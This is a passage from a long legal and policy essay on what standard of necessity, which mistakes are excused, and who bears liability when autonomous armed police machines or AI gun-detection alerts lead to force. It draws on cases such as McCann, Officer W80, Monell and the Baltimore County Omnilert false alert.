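In the parking lot, the officer on foot could probably satisfy California's law by shooting when the man reaches into his jacket. A fast autonomous machine could wait for his hand to come out, so the same shot would be hard to call necessary. The rule would require more of the machine because it is more capable. This is the best reason to prefer a necessity rule to *Graham* for machines, since lawmakers wouldn't have to decide in advance how much better than an officer each machine is.

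California's wording would need some changes before it could apply to machines. It refers to what is feasible for a reasonable officer, but no officer can react as fast as a machine. It also depends on what an officer believes, and an autonomous machine may fire at someone about whom no officer has formed a belief.

### How well must the alternative work?

A necessity rule must also specify how reliable a milder option has to be before police are obliged to try it. If the machine could roll in front of the attendant, and this protected her nine times in ten, an attacker would have a 5% chance of killing her instead of the 50% assumed earlier. In the formula for weighing two mistakes, this raises the certainty needed for shooting from 67% to 95%.

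But if the machine were certain that he was about to attack, the formula would still favor shooting him, because it gives an attacker's death no weight and blocking him would leave the attendant at a 5% risk. If his life had even a tenth of the weight of an innocent person's, the machine would have to block him instead. A legislature that requires police to try a milder option that will probably work, even when an attack is certain, has therefore given the attacker's life some weight, a choice that the formula doesn't settle.

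### Did California's law reduce killings?

The evidence is discouraging. Fatal police shootings in California rose from 135 in 2019 to 148 in 2020, the first year of the state's new deadly force law (CalMatters, *Is California's new police deadly force law making a difference?*). Deaths in police encounters fell from 172 in 2017 to 136 in 2023 (Public Policy Institute of California, *What Happened after California Changed the Rules Related to Police Use*, 2024), but arrests and stops fell steeply during the pandemic, which could explain the decline.

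*Did California Act to Save Lives?* (Powell, 2023) tried to isolate the law's effect by looking for a break in the trend and by comparing California with a statistical estimate of what would have happened there without the law. Neither method produced evidence that the law had reduced fatal shootings. *The Impact of State Laws on Officer-Involved Deaths (OIDs)* (Steele and Qi, 2024) likewise found that states' restrictions on force had negligible effects on deaths, though its data end in 2019, before California's law took effect.

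Some evidence suggests that loosening a rule on force can affect how often police kill. Paul Le Derff found that the French national police killed significantly more people in vehicles after France relaxed its restrictions on police firearms in 2017.

These results don't transfer easily to autonomous machines. A new statute affects an officer only if she learns about it and acts differently under pressure, and CalMatters found that few California officers had received state-certified training on the new standard. Engineers can change every copy of a machine with one update, so a rule that barely changed officers' behavior could still change what machines do. But the engineers have to know what the rule requires, and California's statute gives them little guidance because it doesn't define "necessary."

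### Bad planning in Gibraltar

International standards on police force are stricter still. A United Nations congress adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in 1990, though they are not a binding treaty. They allow police to use firearms against people only to prevent certain grave dangers, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Police may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Under the principles, governments should also equip police in advance with shields and less-lethal weapons, so that they need guns less often, and should evaluate new less-lethal weapons carefully to protect bystanders.

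The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the countries that have joined it, allows a state to take a life only when the force it uses is "no more than absolutely necessary" for purposes such as defending someone from unlawful violence. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights explained how this standard applies to a mistaken killing.

In March 1988 the British authorities expected three members of the Irish Republican Army to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar. The authorities told soldiers from the SAS, an army special forces unit, that the three would probably be armed and could set off a car bomb by pressing a button. The soldiers followed the suspects on foot and shot all three dead. They later testified that each suspect had made a sudden movement, which they took for an attempt to reach a weapon or the button. None of the three had a gun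 or a detonator, and the car they had parked contained no bomb. Police later found the explosives in another car, in Spain.

The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives, so their actions didn't in themselves violate the Convention. But the judges decided by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life in how it planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They hadn't allowed enough for their intelligence being wrong, and had presented some of their guesses to the soldiers almost as facts. Those guesses were far more dangerous because the soldiers had been trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

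The people who design and deploy an autonomous machine could make all of these mistakes. Engineers could program it to treat a dispatcher's report of a gun as certain, so that it took every later movement for an attack. They could also program it to fire until the man stopped moving. A commander could send it to a scene where nobody needed an armed machine. Unlike the soldiers, the engineers would have time to test what happens when the dispatcher is wrong.

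*McCann* therefore gives the duty before the encounter a basis in existing law, at least in Europe. That duty suits software better than it suits an officer, because an officer's own judgment at the scene can correct a bad plan. But the planners in Gibraltar knew whom they were looking for, while an engineer knows nothing about the man in the parking lot. A court could fairly expect her to prepare for people who pull out phones, but not for every strange object someone might carry.

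### Honest mistakes in Britain

A strict rule on necessity can still excuse many mistakes. In December 2015 London police surrounded a car after receiving intelligence that the people inside had guns and planned to free a prisoner on his way to court. An officer known as W80 opened the passenger door and shot one of them, Jermaine Baker, dead. W80 said that Baker had been ordered to put his hands on the dashboard but moved them quickly toward a bag on his chest. The bag contained no gun, though there was an imitation submachine gun in the back of the car.

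Prosecutors brought no charges. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the police, accepted that W80 had honestly expected a gun, but thought that his mistake might have been unreasonable and ordered a disciplinary hearing. The dispute over that hearing reached the UK Supreme Court. An earlier case, *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), had identified three ways to treat a mistaken belief in self-defense:

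- Judge the force by the facts as the person honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was unreasonable. English criminal law uses this approach.
- Do the same, but only if the mistake was a reasonable one. Courts use this approach in civil claims.
- Require that there really was an imminent danger. Lord Scott thought that there was a good deal to be said for this in civil claims, but the court didn't have to decide.

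In *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General*, Lloyd-Jones and Stephens (2023), writing for a unanimous court, chose the second approach for police discipline. One purpose of discipline is to help officers and police forces learn from mistakes, and they can't do that if the inquiry ends once an officer is found to have been honest. In October 2025 a panel still found that W80 had no case to answer (IOPC, *Disciplinary panel finds Met officer who shot Jermaine Baker has no case*, 2025).

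The government has since replaced the court's rule with the criminal test, which *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* had proposed using in misconduct cases too. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords argued for keeping the requirement that a mistake be reasonable (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), but the criminal test took effect on June 30. Officers must now "only use force when they honestly believe this to be necessary", according to the text quoted in Weightmans' *Police misconduct and use of force*. The force must still be proportionate and reasonable in the circumstances as the officer believed them to be.

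The change soon affected the prominent case of Sergeant Martyn Blake, who had shot Chris Kaba in London in 2022 and been acquitted of murder by a jury. In August the IOPC (2026) withdrew its disciplinary case against him. The old test still technically applied to such cases, but the IOPC thought it unfair to dismiss officers for conduct that would no longer be misconduct, as its *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) explains.

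British misconduct rules now require force to be necessary, but they excuse honest but unreasonable mistakes, and *Graham* would not. Anyone who proposes a necessity rule for machines therefore also has to specify which mistakes it excuses. The UK Government justified the change by citing the "incredibly high pressure" that officers work under. That reason applies to a hurried human operator but not to an autonomous machine.

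### What would a machine honestly believe?

A test of honesty alone would excuse nearly every mistake that an autonomous machine could make. The machine's belief would most obviously be the estimate it records. If its software puts the chance of a gun at 96% and it fires, the record matches what it did and it has no motive to lie, however bad the estimate was.

The reason for the test doesn't apply to machines either. Lord Scott explained in *Ashley* that, as a general rule, criminal law shouldn't punish people for honest mistakes, but nobody would be punishing the machine.

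The second approach makes more sense, because a court can examine whether an estimate was reasonable. It can ask whether the makers had tested the software on phones in the dark, whether the software's 96% estimates are right 96% of the time, and whether the software kept relying on a camera covered in rain.

Looking for the honest belief in a human instead is also difficult. The engineers have beliefs about how well the detector works, but none about this particular man. An operator does have beliefs about him, perhaps because her screen displays the word "gun". Lloyd-Jones and Stephens wrote that officers may normally rely on intelligence that reaches them properly, unless they have reason to doubt it. A court could easily extend this to the word on the screen. The operator's mistake would then be reasonable, and under the second approach a faulty detector could lead her to kill a harmless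 man without anyone breaking the rule. *McCann* shows that a court can close this gap by faulting the planning that produced the bad information, even if it excuses the person who relied on it.

Under the third approach, shooting a harmless man would always be wrongful. Like strict liability, this rule could determine whether his family gets compensation, but not when a machine may fire. The rule is easier to accept for an autonomous machine than for an officer, because no frightened person has to take the blame for a reasonable mistake.

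### Hindsight and hesitation

Police groups have two main objections to necessity rules. The first is that the rules lead people to judge officers in hindsight. PORAC, an association of California police officers, opposed AB 931 on the grounds that someone will always claim afterwards that there was an alternative to deadly force. The second is that officers who expect to be judged this way will hesitate and get hurt.

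There is little sign that California's new law made officers hesitate to shoot. If it had, fatal shootings should have fallen, and Powell found no evidence that they did. This is weak reassurance, because Powell studied fatal shootings, not injuries to officers, and the law was milder than the bill PORAC opposed.

The makers of an autonomous machine might also build in too much delay, but they can measure its effect and adjust it in a way that nobody can adjust an officer's hesitation. They can run thousands of simulated encounters with a half-second delay, count how many attendants die because of it, and then repeat the test with a shorter delay.

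Recorded sensor data would answer part of the hindsight objection. A West Midlands officer shot Sean Fitzgerald, who was holding a phone, and said he had mistaken it for a gun. In 2023 the IOPC (2026) thought a misconduct panel could find that the officer hadn't honestly believed this. It dropped the case after an inquest produced new evidence, including expert testimony and a digital reconstruction. In a similar case, a machine's record could show much sooner what its cameras had picked up and how it had classified the phone, and a court could judge the shot on those facts.

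If the man really had a gun and the machine shot him before he raised it, nobody can tell from the record whether he would have dropped it. Whether the shooting was necessary depends on what he would have done, just as it would if an officer had shot him.

Recordings could even make PORAC's complaint more justified. An expert witness could replay the encounter with a thousand different settings until the man survived. To guard against this, a court could ask whether the makers had reason to choose that setting beforehand, and how it would have performed in other encounters. Waiting two more seconds might have saved this man but led to the deaths of several attendants in other encounters.

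Hindsight can distort a court's view of planning as well. The nine dissenting judges in *McCann* warned against it, noting that if the authorities had arrested the suspects at the border, they might have had to release the suspects for lack of evidence. For an autonomous machine, dated test results could show what its makers knew when they chose the settings. An outside body would have to hold copies, because a company facing a lawsuit has a reason to get rid of unfavorable results.

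## Who would be held to a higher standard?

A stricter standard has to apply to people or organizations, because nobody can sue, punish or deter an autonomous machine. Several people might be responsible for what the machine does, and each could blame another.

Suppose a city's autonomous machine faces the man in the parking lot. He reaches into his jacket for his phone, and the machine shoots him dead. It could safely have waited to see his hand, but the police chief had chosen a setting that let it fire when someone reached for something. A sergeant had sent it to the scene, and a private company had built it. The man's family wants someone held responsible for his death.

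### A civil rights claim against the sergeant

Section 1983 covers state and local officials but not federal ones. If the machine had belonged to the FBI, winning damages might have been harder for the family than at any time in the nation's history, according to testimony submitted to the Maryland General Assembly in 2026.

The sergeant works for the city, so the family can sue her, but she didn't shoot anyone. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that officials are liable for their own misconduct, not their subordinates'. A court would probably apply the same rule to a machine under her command. The family would have to show that her decision to send the machine was unreasonable, which would be difficult after a report of an armed robbery.

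Isaacs and colleagues would treat a robot as the officer's agent when police direct it to do something harmful. That approach fits cases where a remote operator presses the button. When a robot carries out a proper task in an unpredictable and harmful way, they suggest that both the police and the maker should perhaps be liable. They also think that the police's liability should increase with the robot's autonomy, because otherwise a department could avoid blame by supervising its machines less.

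Even if the sergeant violated the Constitution, she would have qualified immunity unless the rule she broke was clearly established, and courts can demand a very close match with earlier cases. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued because police had released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier decision had forbidden releasing a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the court considered that case too different. The Supreme Court also enforces the requirement. In 2021 it ruled for police in two excessive force cases without hearing argument (Constitutional Law Reporter, *Supreme Court Sides With Police in Two Qualified Immunity Cases*, 2021).

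The family would have no earlier case about an autonomous police machine to cite. A judge could also dismiss their claim without deciding whether the shooting was lawful, and then the next family would have no case to cite either.

In *What Happens When Police Robots Violate the Constitution?* (2018), Sankar proposes making qualified immunity easier to defeat when a robot uses force, except in emergencies. That exception could undo most of the proposal, because police would describe nearly every shooting as an emergency. The exception makes sense for a remote operator who had two seconds to decide, but a later emergency doesn't excuse the police chief, who had plenty of time to choose the robot's setting.

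### A claim against the city

Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city has to pay under Section 1983 when its own policy or custom caused the violation, not just because one of its employees broke the law. The Supreme Court held in *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986) that a single decision by an official with the final say can count as policy.

An officer who shoots a man reaching into his jacket decides in a moment, about one person, so her decision is usually not a city policy. The chief's setting for the machine looks much more like a policy, because the chief picked it from several alternatives, had time to consult engineers and lawyers, and applied it in advance to everyone the machine would meet. If the department owns fifty copies of the machine, all fifty follow that setting.

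This improves the family's position in two ways. Cities have no qualified immunity, so the lack of earlier robot cases would not defeat the claim. The allowance for split-second judgments also does not obviously apply to a decision that took months.

The claim could still fail for several reasons:

- **The shooting may not violate the Constitution.** A reasonable officer could have fired when the man reached. If the court holds the machine to the same test, the city has caused no violation.
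- **The city may not have chosen the setting.** If the chief simply left the factory setting alone, the family would have to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious danger. Courts usually look for a pattern of similar violations, and the first family has no pattern to show.
- **The machine may have malfunctioned.** In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police blocked a road with a truck and a fleeing driver crashed into it. The Supreme Court held that they had seized him "through means intentionally applied", but that a police car that slips its brake and pins someone by accident seizes nobody. A machine that takes a phone for a gun and fires is more like the roadblock. One that fires because of a short circuit is more like the runaway car.
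- **The machine may belong to a state agency.** States can't be sued for damages under Section 1983.

A state legislature could remove the first obstacle by requiring machines to wait when they safely can. But Section 1983 enforces only federal rights, so the new state rule might change little unless the legislature also gave families a right to sue under it.

### A claim against the maker

Isaacs and colleagues expect lawsuits over police robots to focus on their manufacturers, because qualified immunity blocks so many claims against officers. They think such suits could make parts of the industry unprofitable for a time.

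The family has a good argument that the machine's design was defective. A reasonable alternative existed, since the same machine with a different setting would have waited. The company would answer that the settings were adjustable and that the chief chose this one. If the company knew that departments were choosing dangerous settings, the family could reply that it should have locked those settings. Isaacs and colleagues make a similar argument about a robot whose maker has seen a pattern of harmful use and still hasn't added a lockout.

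The argument is weaker if the setting was sensible and the detector made a rare mistake. The family may then have to show that a better detector was feasible, using test results that the company holds.

Legislators can also shield a maker. The Kansas City Defender reports that Evolv and Omnilert, which sell weapon detection systems to schools, both received designations under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law that limits what sellers of antiterrorism technology owe after a terrorist attack. The law wouldn't protect the maker here, since the man in the parking lot wasn't a terrorist, but makers of armed robots could ask for broader protection.

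### Criminal charges and a compensation fund

Prosecutors would have trouble finding anyone to charge. Even in Maryland, where the law requires police force to be necessary and proportional, prosecutors must prove that the force was intentionally excessive, according to The Daily Record (2026). State officials decided not to charge the officers in a fatal shooting at a housing community because they didn't expect a conviction. Nobody intended excessive force against the man in the parking lot, since the sergeant expected the machine to work properly and the engineers had never heard of him.

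A charge based on recklessness is more plausible. It might succeed against an engineer who had seen the detector mistake phones for guns in testing and released it anyway. Without such evidence, prosecutors may charge whoever was nearest the machine. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

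Isaacs and colleagues doubt that courts will compensate everyone police robots harm. They propose a fund like the federal program for people injured by vaccines. Robot makers and police departments would pay into it, claims would go to a special court, and qualified immunity would not apply. Regulators could set a separate tax for each product, so a company whose robots had hurt more people would pay more.

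The tax would give makers a reason to improve their machines even if no family won a lawsuit. But an agency that has budgeted for the tax might care less about one more claim, so a fund wouldn't remove the need for a rule on when a machine may shoot.

### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

Police already respond to alerts from software that looks for guns. On October 20, 2025, one of these alerts led officers to point guns at teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

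Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos while he waited with friends for a ride home after football practice. The school's cameras were connected to software from Omnilert. According to the students' lawsuit, the software estimated a 90% chance of a gun. An Omnilert employee reviewed the images and forwarded the alert. The Banner, a Baltimore news organization, reports that the alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department.

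Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, gives the times:

- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued the alert.
- By 7:06 school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images, decided there was no threat and canceled it.
- At 7:17 the principal, who had seen the original alert, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived.

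The complaint describes six police cars and many officers with guns drawn. They ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) reports that the complaint also quotes several officers. One told the students that "AI is not the best." Another said, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

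Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that the software had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand as well as the bag. The principal told investigators that she had watched the video and tried to reach safety staff, and had noticed the cancellation only after police cleared the grounds. Anyone zooming in on the image on a phone could easily miss the cancellation message. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the same app, and training staff twice a year.

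According to The Banner, the report also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyzes moving objects and doesn't consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. The report's reasoning is weak because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Only a comparison of its error rates would show whether it does. The same problem affects Hamilton and Shackelford's hope, in *Robocops to the Rescue?* (2025), that the "inherent technological objectivity" of police robots can reduce racial bias if police manage them properly.

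People disagreed about whom to blame. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, wanted an independent investigation and said the school system should fire the principal if the facts warranted it. Omnilert said its system had worked as designed by finding a possible threat and sending it to people for review. Police defended the response, although WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes video of officers doubting the alert. The school district retrained its staff.

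On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school system, the principal and police officers. They make constitutional and negligence claims, and they ask the court to stop the county from using AI gun detection software until it adopts proper checks (Bot Mutiny, *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag*, 2026). Eberhart's *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (2026) treats the case as a test for the industry.

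The complaint also alleges that school officials introduced the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). This is close to a claim about policy, and it may be the students' best one. People caught the software's mistake within two minutes, but the procedure for making sure that everyone knew failed.

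Omnilert is also being sued over the opposite mistake. A student wounded in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. A maker has a reason to balance missed guns against false alarms only if it may have to pay damages for both. If courts punished only missed guns, the company could protect itself by sending more alerts, and police would confront more unarmed students. It could respond to penalties for false alarms alone by sending fewer alerts, but it would then miss more guns.

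### May an officer rely on the alert?

By the time the Kenwood alert reached the officers in the cars, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), officers may stop someone because of another department's bulletin, but only if the people who issued it had good enough grounds. The responding officers could therefore have acted reasonably even though the report was baseless, and the people who passed it on would bear more of the responsibility.

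The police department is in a worse position than its individual officers. Ten of its members had received the alert, and a police representative, identified in the complaint as a sergeant, helped cancel it, so somebody in the department knew there was no gun. Under *Graham*, courts judge officers by the facts available to them, so the department's knowledge may not count against an officer who never learned of the cancellation, but it strengthens the case against the county's procedures.

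Omnilert's alerts were weak evidence even before this one was canceled. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required notifying police. So out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required a call to the police. Matthews warns that the other alerts weren't all false, because some involved replica guns or objects worth checking. But an officer who knew only that Omnilert had sent an alert would have little reason to think a student was armed. An alert that school safety staff had confirmed would be much stronger evidence, and police could easily have assumed from the principal's call that staff had confirmed this one.

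Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about drug-sniffing dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that police didn't have to produce a complete record of a dog's hits and misses in the field. Good results in training or certification could be enough, if the defendant had a chance to challenge them. The Court pointed out that a dog that seems wrong may have smelled drugs that were no longer there.

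That excuse doesn't apply to a camera, because the images remain and someone can usually check whether the object was a gun. Courts should therefore give a detector's field record more weight than a dog's, and be slower to accept the maker's certificate.

On this evidence, an alert is a reason to look more closely, and perhaps to approach with care. It would be unreasonable to shoot someone because of an alert alone, but an alert can change how officers interpret what happens next. If one of the Kenwood students had run, the officers would have been facing a fleeing suspect with a supposed gun, and flight is one of the *Graham* factors.

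### When the software finds no weapon

In the opposite case, an officer's glasses correctly display the word "phone" before she shoots. Under the rule against hindsight, a court should consider how much reason she had to trust the reading when it appeared, not whether it was correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the men who pull a dark object from a jacket in such encounters have a gun. The software misses one gun in ten and correctly clears 95 out of 100 harmless objects. Among 200 such men, it clears 10 who have guns and 95 who don't, so about 10% of the men it clears have a gun. That is well below the 50% chance of a threat that the earlier calculation required for shooting when the officer and the attendant were both at risk. An officer who knew how good the software was and had time to read its message would be unreasonable to fire at a man it had cleared.

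An officer may still have a good excuse, though. She may need only about four-tenths of a second to fire once she sees a gun come up, and she may not read anything in that time. The message also means little while the man's hand is still inside his jacket, because the camera can't see what he is holding. An officer who has watched the software miss real guns would also have reason to distrust it.

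Courts should not treat "gun" and "no gun" readings differently without a good reason. If they accept "gun" as grounds for force but let officers ignore "no gun" from equally reliable software, the software can increase the number of people police shoot but can't reduce it. A department could prevent some of this with a policy requiring an officer who disagrees with the software to take cover and look again if she has time.

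### Private robots and school drones

Joh followed her article on police robots with *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017). It is the only law review article specifically about private security robots in AELE's *Law Enforcement Use of Robots*, a reading list last updated in 2019.

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it normally doesn't apply to a mall's security company. A private guard relies mostly on the ordinary law of self-defense and defense of others. That law generally allows deadly force only when she reasonably believes it is necessary to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, so in this respect it is stricter than *Graham*. The company also lacks the protection that *Monell* gives cities, because private employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job.

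Courts long ago decided cases about private machines that shoot people without a human decision at the time. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a California man had rigged a pistol to fire when someone opened his garage door, and it shot a 16-year-old burglar in the face. The man argued that a person may use a device to do whatever he could lawfully have done in person. The California Supreme Court refused to adopt that rule in criminal cases and upheld his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon. It reasoned that someone who is present may realize that deadly force isn't necessary, while deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion."

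*Ceballos* is a rare example of a court refusing to hold a machine's use of force to the same standard as a person's. It also shows that someone who sets a weapon in advance can be convicted. The court's reasoning applies less strongly to a modern robot, because the robot could distinguish a burglar from a firefighter and the pistol in the garage could not. But the owner would still have to prove that the robot could do so reliably.

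The drone pilots who guard schools are harder to classify, because in some places the state pays their company to protect public schools. A court might treat them as government actors, as the Supreme Court did with a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract. They would then have to obey the Fourth Amendment and might not have qualified immunity, which the Court has denied to guards at a privately run prison. If they count as private citizens, Florida law may favor them more, because it gives people who justifiably use force to defend others immunity from both lawsuits and prosecution. A student mistakenly rammed by a drone could spend years finding out which rules applied. Schools and legislatures could settle much of this beforehand by stating in the contract or a statute which standard the pilots must meet and who pays for mistakes.

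### What a court would need to see

No court could enforce a stricter standard without good records. If a machine may fire only when its confidence is at least 95%, someone must be able to check what its confidence was and whether its estimates were reliable.

| Record | What it would help a court decide |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from the whole encounter | What the machine could have detected |
| The machine's estimates, with exact times | Whether it met the required certainty, and whether it could have waited |
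| Software version, settings and who approved them | Whether the city or the maker chose the rule it followed |
| Everything that appeared on a human's screen | Whether that person had a fair chance to notice a warning or cancellation |
| Tests before deployment, including failed ones | What the maker and the city knew |
| Earlier alerts and what police found | How often an alert is right |
| Tests with hidden and partly visible guns | How often the software misses one |

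The Kenwood case shows why the records must cover people as well as software. A log of messages would show that the system had sent a cancellation, but not that the principal's enlarged picture could have hidden it. School officials said administrators had received training before the software went live, but they produced no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't confirm the training had happened.

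The records also need clear definitions. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County's schools as false positives, while the inspector general counted alerts that didn't require police. A replica gun could be a false alarm under one definition and a correct alert under the other. Alert logs also don't include the guns the software missed, so somebody has to test it with guns.

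Isaacs and colleagues would consider requiring operators to record every deployment from start to finish, with the video deleted after a set period unless it is relevant to an investigation. Deleting the video limits surveillance, but the period must be long enough for an injured person to find a lawyer. They would also require police to release certain videos, such as those showing officers using force.

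Makers will object that test results and settings are trade secrets, but judges can already let the other side's lawyers and experts examine such material without making it public. Lost records are a harder problem, because a family can't prove what was in them. A statute could require courts to presume that missing data would have shown the force to be unjustified, unless the city or the maker proves otherwise. Without that presumption, a strict standard could benefit cities and makers that keep poor records.

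Courts can use even perfect records only after someone has been hurt. Isaacs and colleagues therefore suggest that a government agency may eventually need to license police robots and test them before companies can sell them. The agency could require the records as a condition of the license. Unlike a court, which sees only the case in front of it, the agency would see failures from every city.

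## Should machines be allowed to decide on force at all?

An agency that licensed police robots could also refuse ever to license one that decides on force by itself. Many human rights lawyers and campaigners want the law to require that refusal. They think it is unacceptable for a machine to choose whom to shoot, however well it scores on tests and however strict the legal standard. Some would also ban police from arming remotely operated machines.

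Only some of the opponents' objections depend on how well the machines work. Much of the present case against armed robots would be gone if a company sold a machine that mistook phones for guns far less often than officers do, made no more mistakes about Black people than about white people, and had withstood every attempt to hack it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article about war, advises opponents to stress the principle that humans should make decisions about life and death, because engineers can't easily overcome that objection.

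### Error, bias and hacking

EFF made the practical case against letting machines decide on force in 2021. Face recognition, gunshot detectors and license plate readers often raise false alarms, which already send armed officers after innocent people. If the machine that raised the alarm were also armed and autonomous, there might be no officer to notice the mistake. EFF also expects hackers to target armed robots, since hackers have already taken over police surveillance cameras.

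These are good reasons not to let today's machines decide on force, but they don't justify a permanent ban. Officers also make mistakes and treat people unequally, and machines might eventually do better.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, expected machines to do better than soldiers in war. Soldiers sometimes shoot too early because they are afraid, or commit crimes because they are angry that friends were killed. A robot feels neither emotion, and it can hold its fire longer because losing a robot costs only money. Arkin cited a U.S. Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He thought robots could behave more lawfully than people under that kind of strain, though not perfectly, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

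*Bad Cop, No Robot* (Kristian, 2020) applies the idea to police before rejecting it. In July 2016 Jeronimo Yanez, a Minnesota police officer, stopped Philando Castile's car. Castile told him he had a gun, which he was licensed to carry, and Yanez shot him dead moments later, thinking Castile was reaching for it. Kristian writes that a robot would not have fired unless somebody had programmed it to.

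That condition matters because a machine set to treat a reported gun and a moving hand as a lethal threat would have killed Castile even though it felt no fear. Arkin gives a good reason to think that machines can take the risk of waiting, but that doesn't mean a police department would set them to wait.

### Killing without a human decision

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, thought that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in policing, and that the case against them was even stronger there than in war. Police have a duty to protect the public, while soldiers have no such duty toward the enemy. Human rights law also requires a judgment about the particular person: whether he is a threat, whether force is necessary and whether something milder would work. Heyns thought this called for more personal involvement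 than most decisions in battle. Without meaningful human control of the weapon, that involvement is missing, and the person's rights to life, bodily integrity and dignity are at risk.

Heyns did not object to all automation. Software can help a human who stays in control make better decisions, but because she has more control, he would hold her to a higher standard of responsibility. So he would ban the autonomous machine and treat the operator of a remote one more strictly than an officer on foot. In a similar recommendation about policing protests, which the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will quotes, he and another UN expert said that officers who use advanced technology must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

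Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, covers policing as well as war. It finds that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, according to Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A machine with better judgment might satisfy the right to life if it killed only when it had to. Privacy would be harder to protect, since a machine that picks out targets with sensors has to watch everyone else too.

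The objection from dignity applies however accurate machines become. On this view, a machine kills a man merely because he matches a pattern. Nobody considers him as a person, and he has nobody to plead with. Heyns (2017) rejected full autonomy in war on similar grounds, even where the machines might save lives. But Sharkey (2018) notes that several writers have criticized relying on dignity in this debate, and the parking lot example suggests one difficulty. The officer on foot also reacts to a pattern, a hand going into a jacket, and the man has no time to plead with her either. In the invented figures used earlier, officers killed 10 harmless people in 1,000 such encounters and machines killed 4, so a harmless man given the choice would surely rather face the machine.

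The objection to letting machines decide on force is more convincing in a siege than in a two-second encounter. In Dallas, Larry Gordon talked with Micah Johnson for four hours, and police had time to think about what they had heard. Requiring a human decision does little harm when there is that much time. When there are only two seconds, requiring one may lead to deaths, and the human adds much less.

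### The freedom to hold back

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object even to autonomous weapons that would follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Those laws permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but don't oblige them to, so a soldier with an enemy in his sights may let him go. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom part of human dignity and essential to keeping war humane. They fear that machines would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized".

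American police have the same freedom, because *Graham* permits force in some situations but doesn't require it. Dallas officers who drew their guns usually didn't fire, though nobody knows how often they could lawfully have shot.

Engineers could program restraint too, for example with the bias toward inaction that Sinclair suggested. That wouldn't satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, who value the choice to show restraint, but a man whose life the bias saved probably wouldn't care whether anyone had chosen to spare him. The bias would also apply to everyone alike, whereas an officer may spare only the people she finds sympathetic.

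Mercy is also riskier in policing. If the man in the parking lot really is about to shoot the attendant, sparing him endangers her life. The argument is stronger for less-lethal force. An officer can decide not to use her Taser on a drunk teenager who is kicking a parking meter, and let his brother take him home. Engineers could not list every such case in advance. Officers have the most room for mercy when deciding whether to use less-lethal weapons, yet legislators tend to treat these weapons as the safer ones to put on machines.

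### MacIntosh's case for automation

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues instead that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate law enforcement as far as possible. The rule of law means applying the same principles impartially to everyone, but the people who use their discretion to enforce them are biased, tired and weak-willed. He argues that robots could be free of these failings. Fallible people would still design the robots, but without the pressure of a real emergency, and judges, legislators and interest groups could check the work.

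He would accept machines that do a particular job at least as well as the people in the justice system, because the system already tolerates some mistakes by those people. Ordinary delegation to a robot also seems to him much like delegation to an officer, because nobody directly controls either on patrol.

MacIntosh thinks following rules is easy for a machine but recognizing things is hard. That is awkward for his argument, because in the parking lot the decision about force depends almost entirely on recognizing what the man has in his hand.

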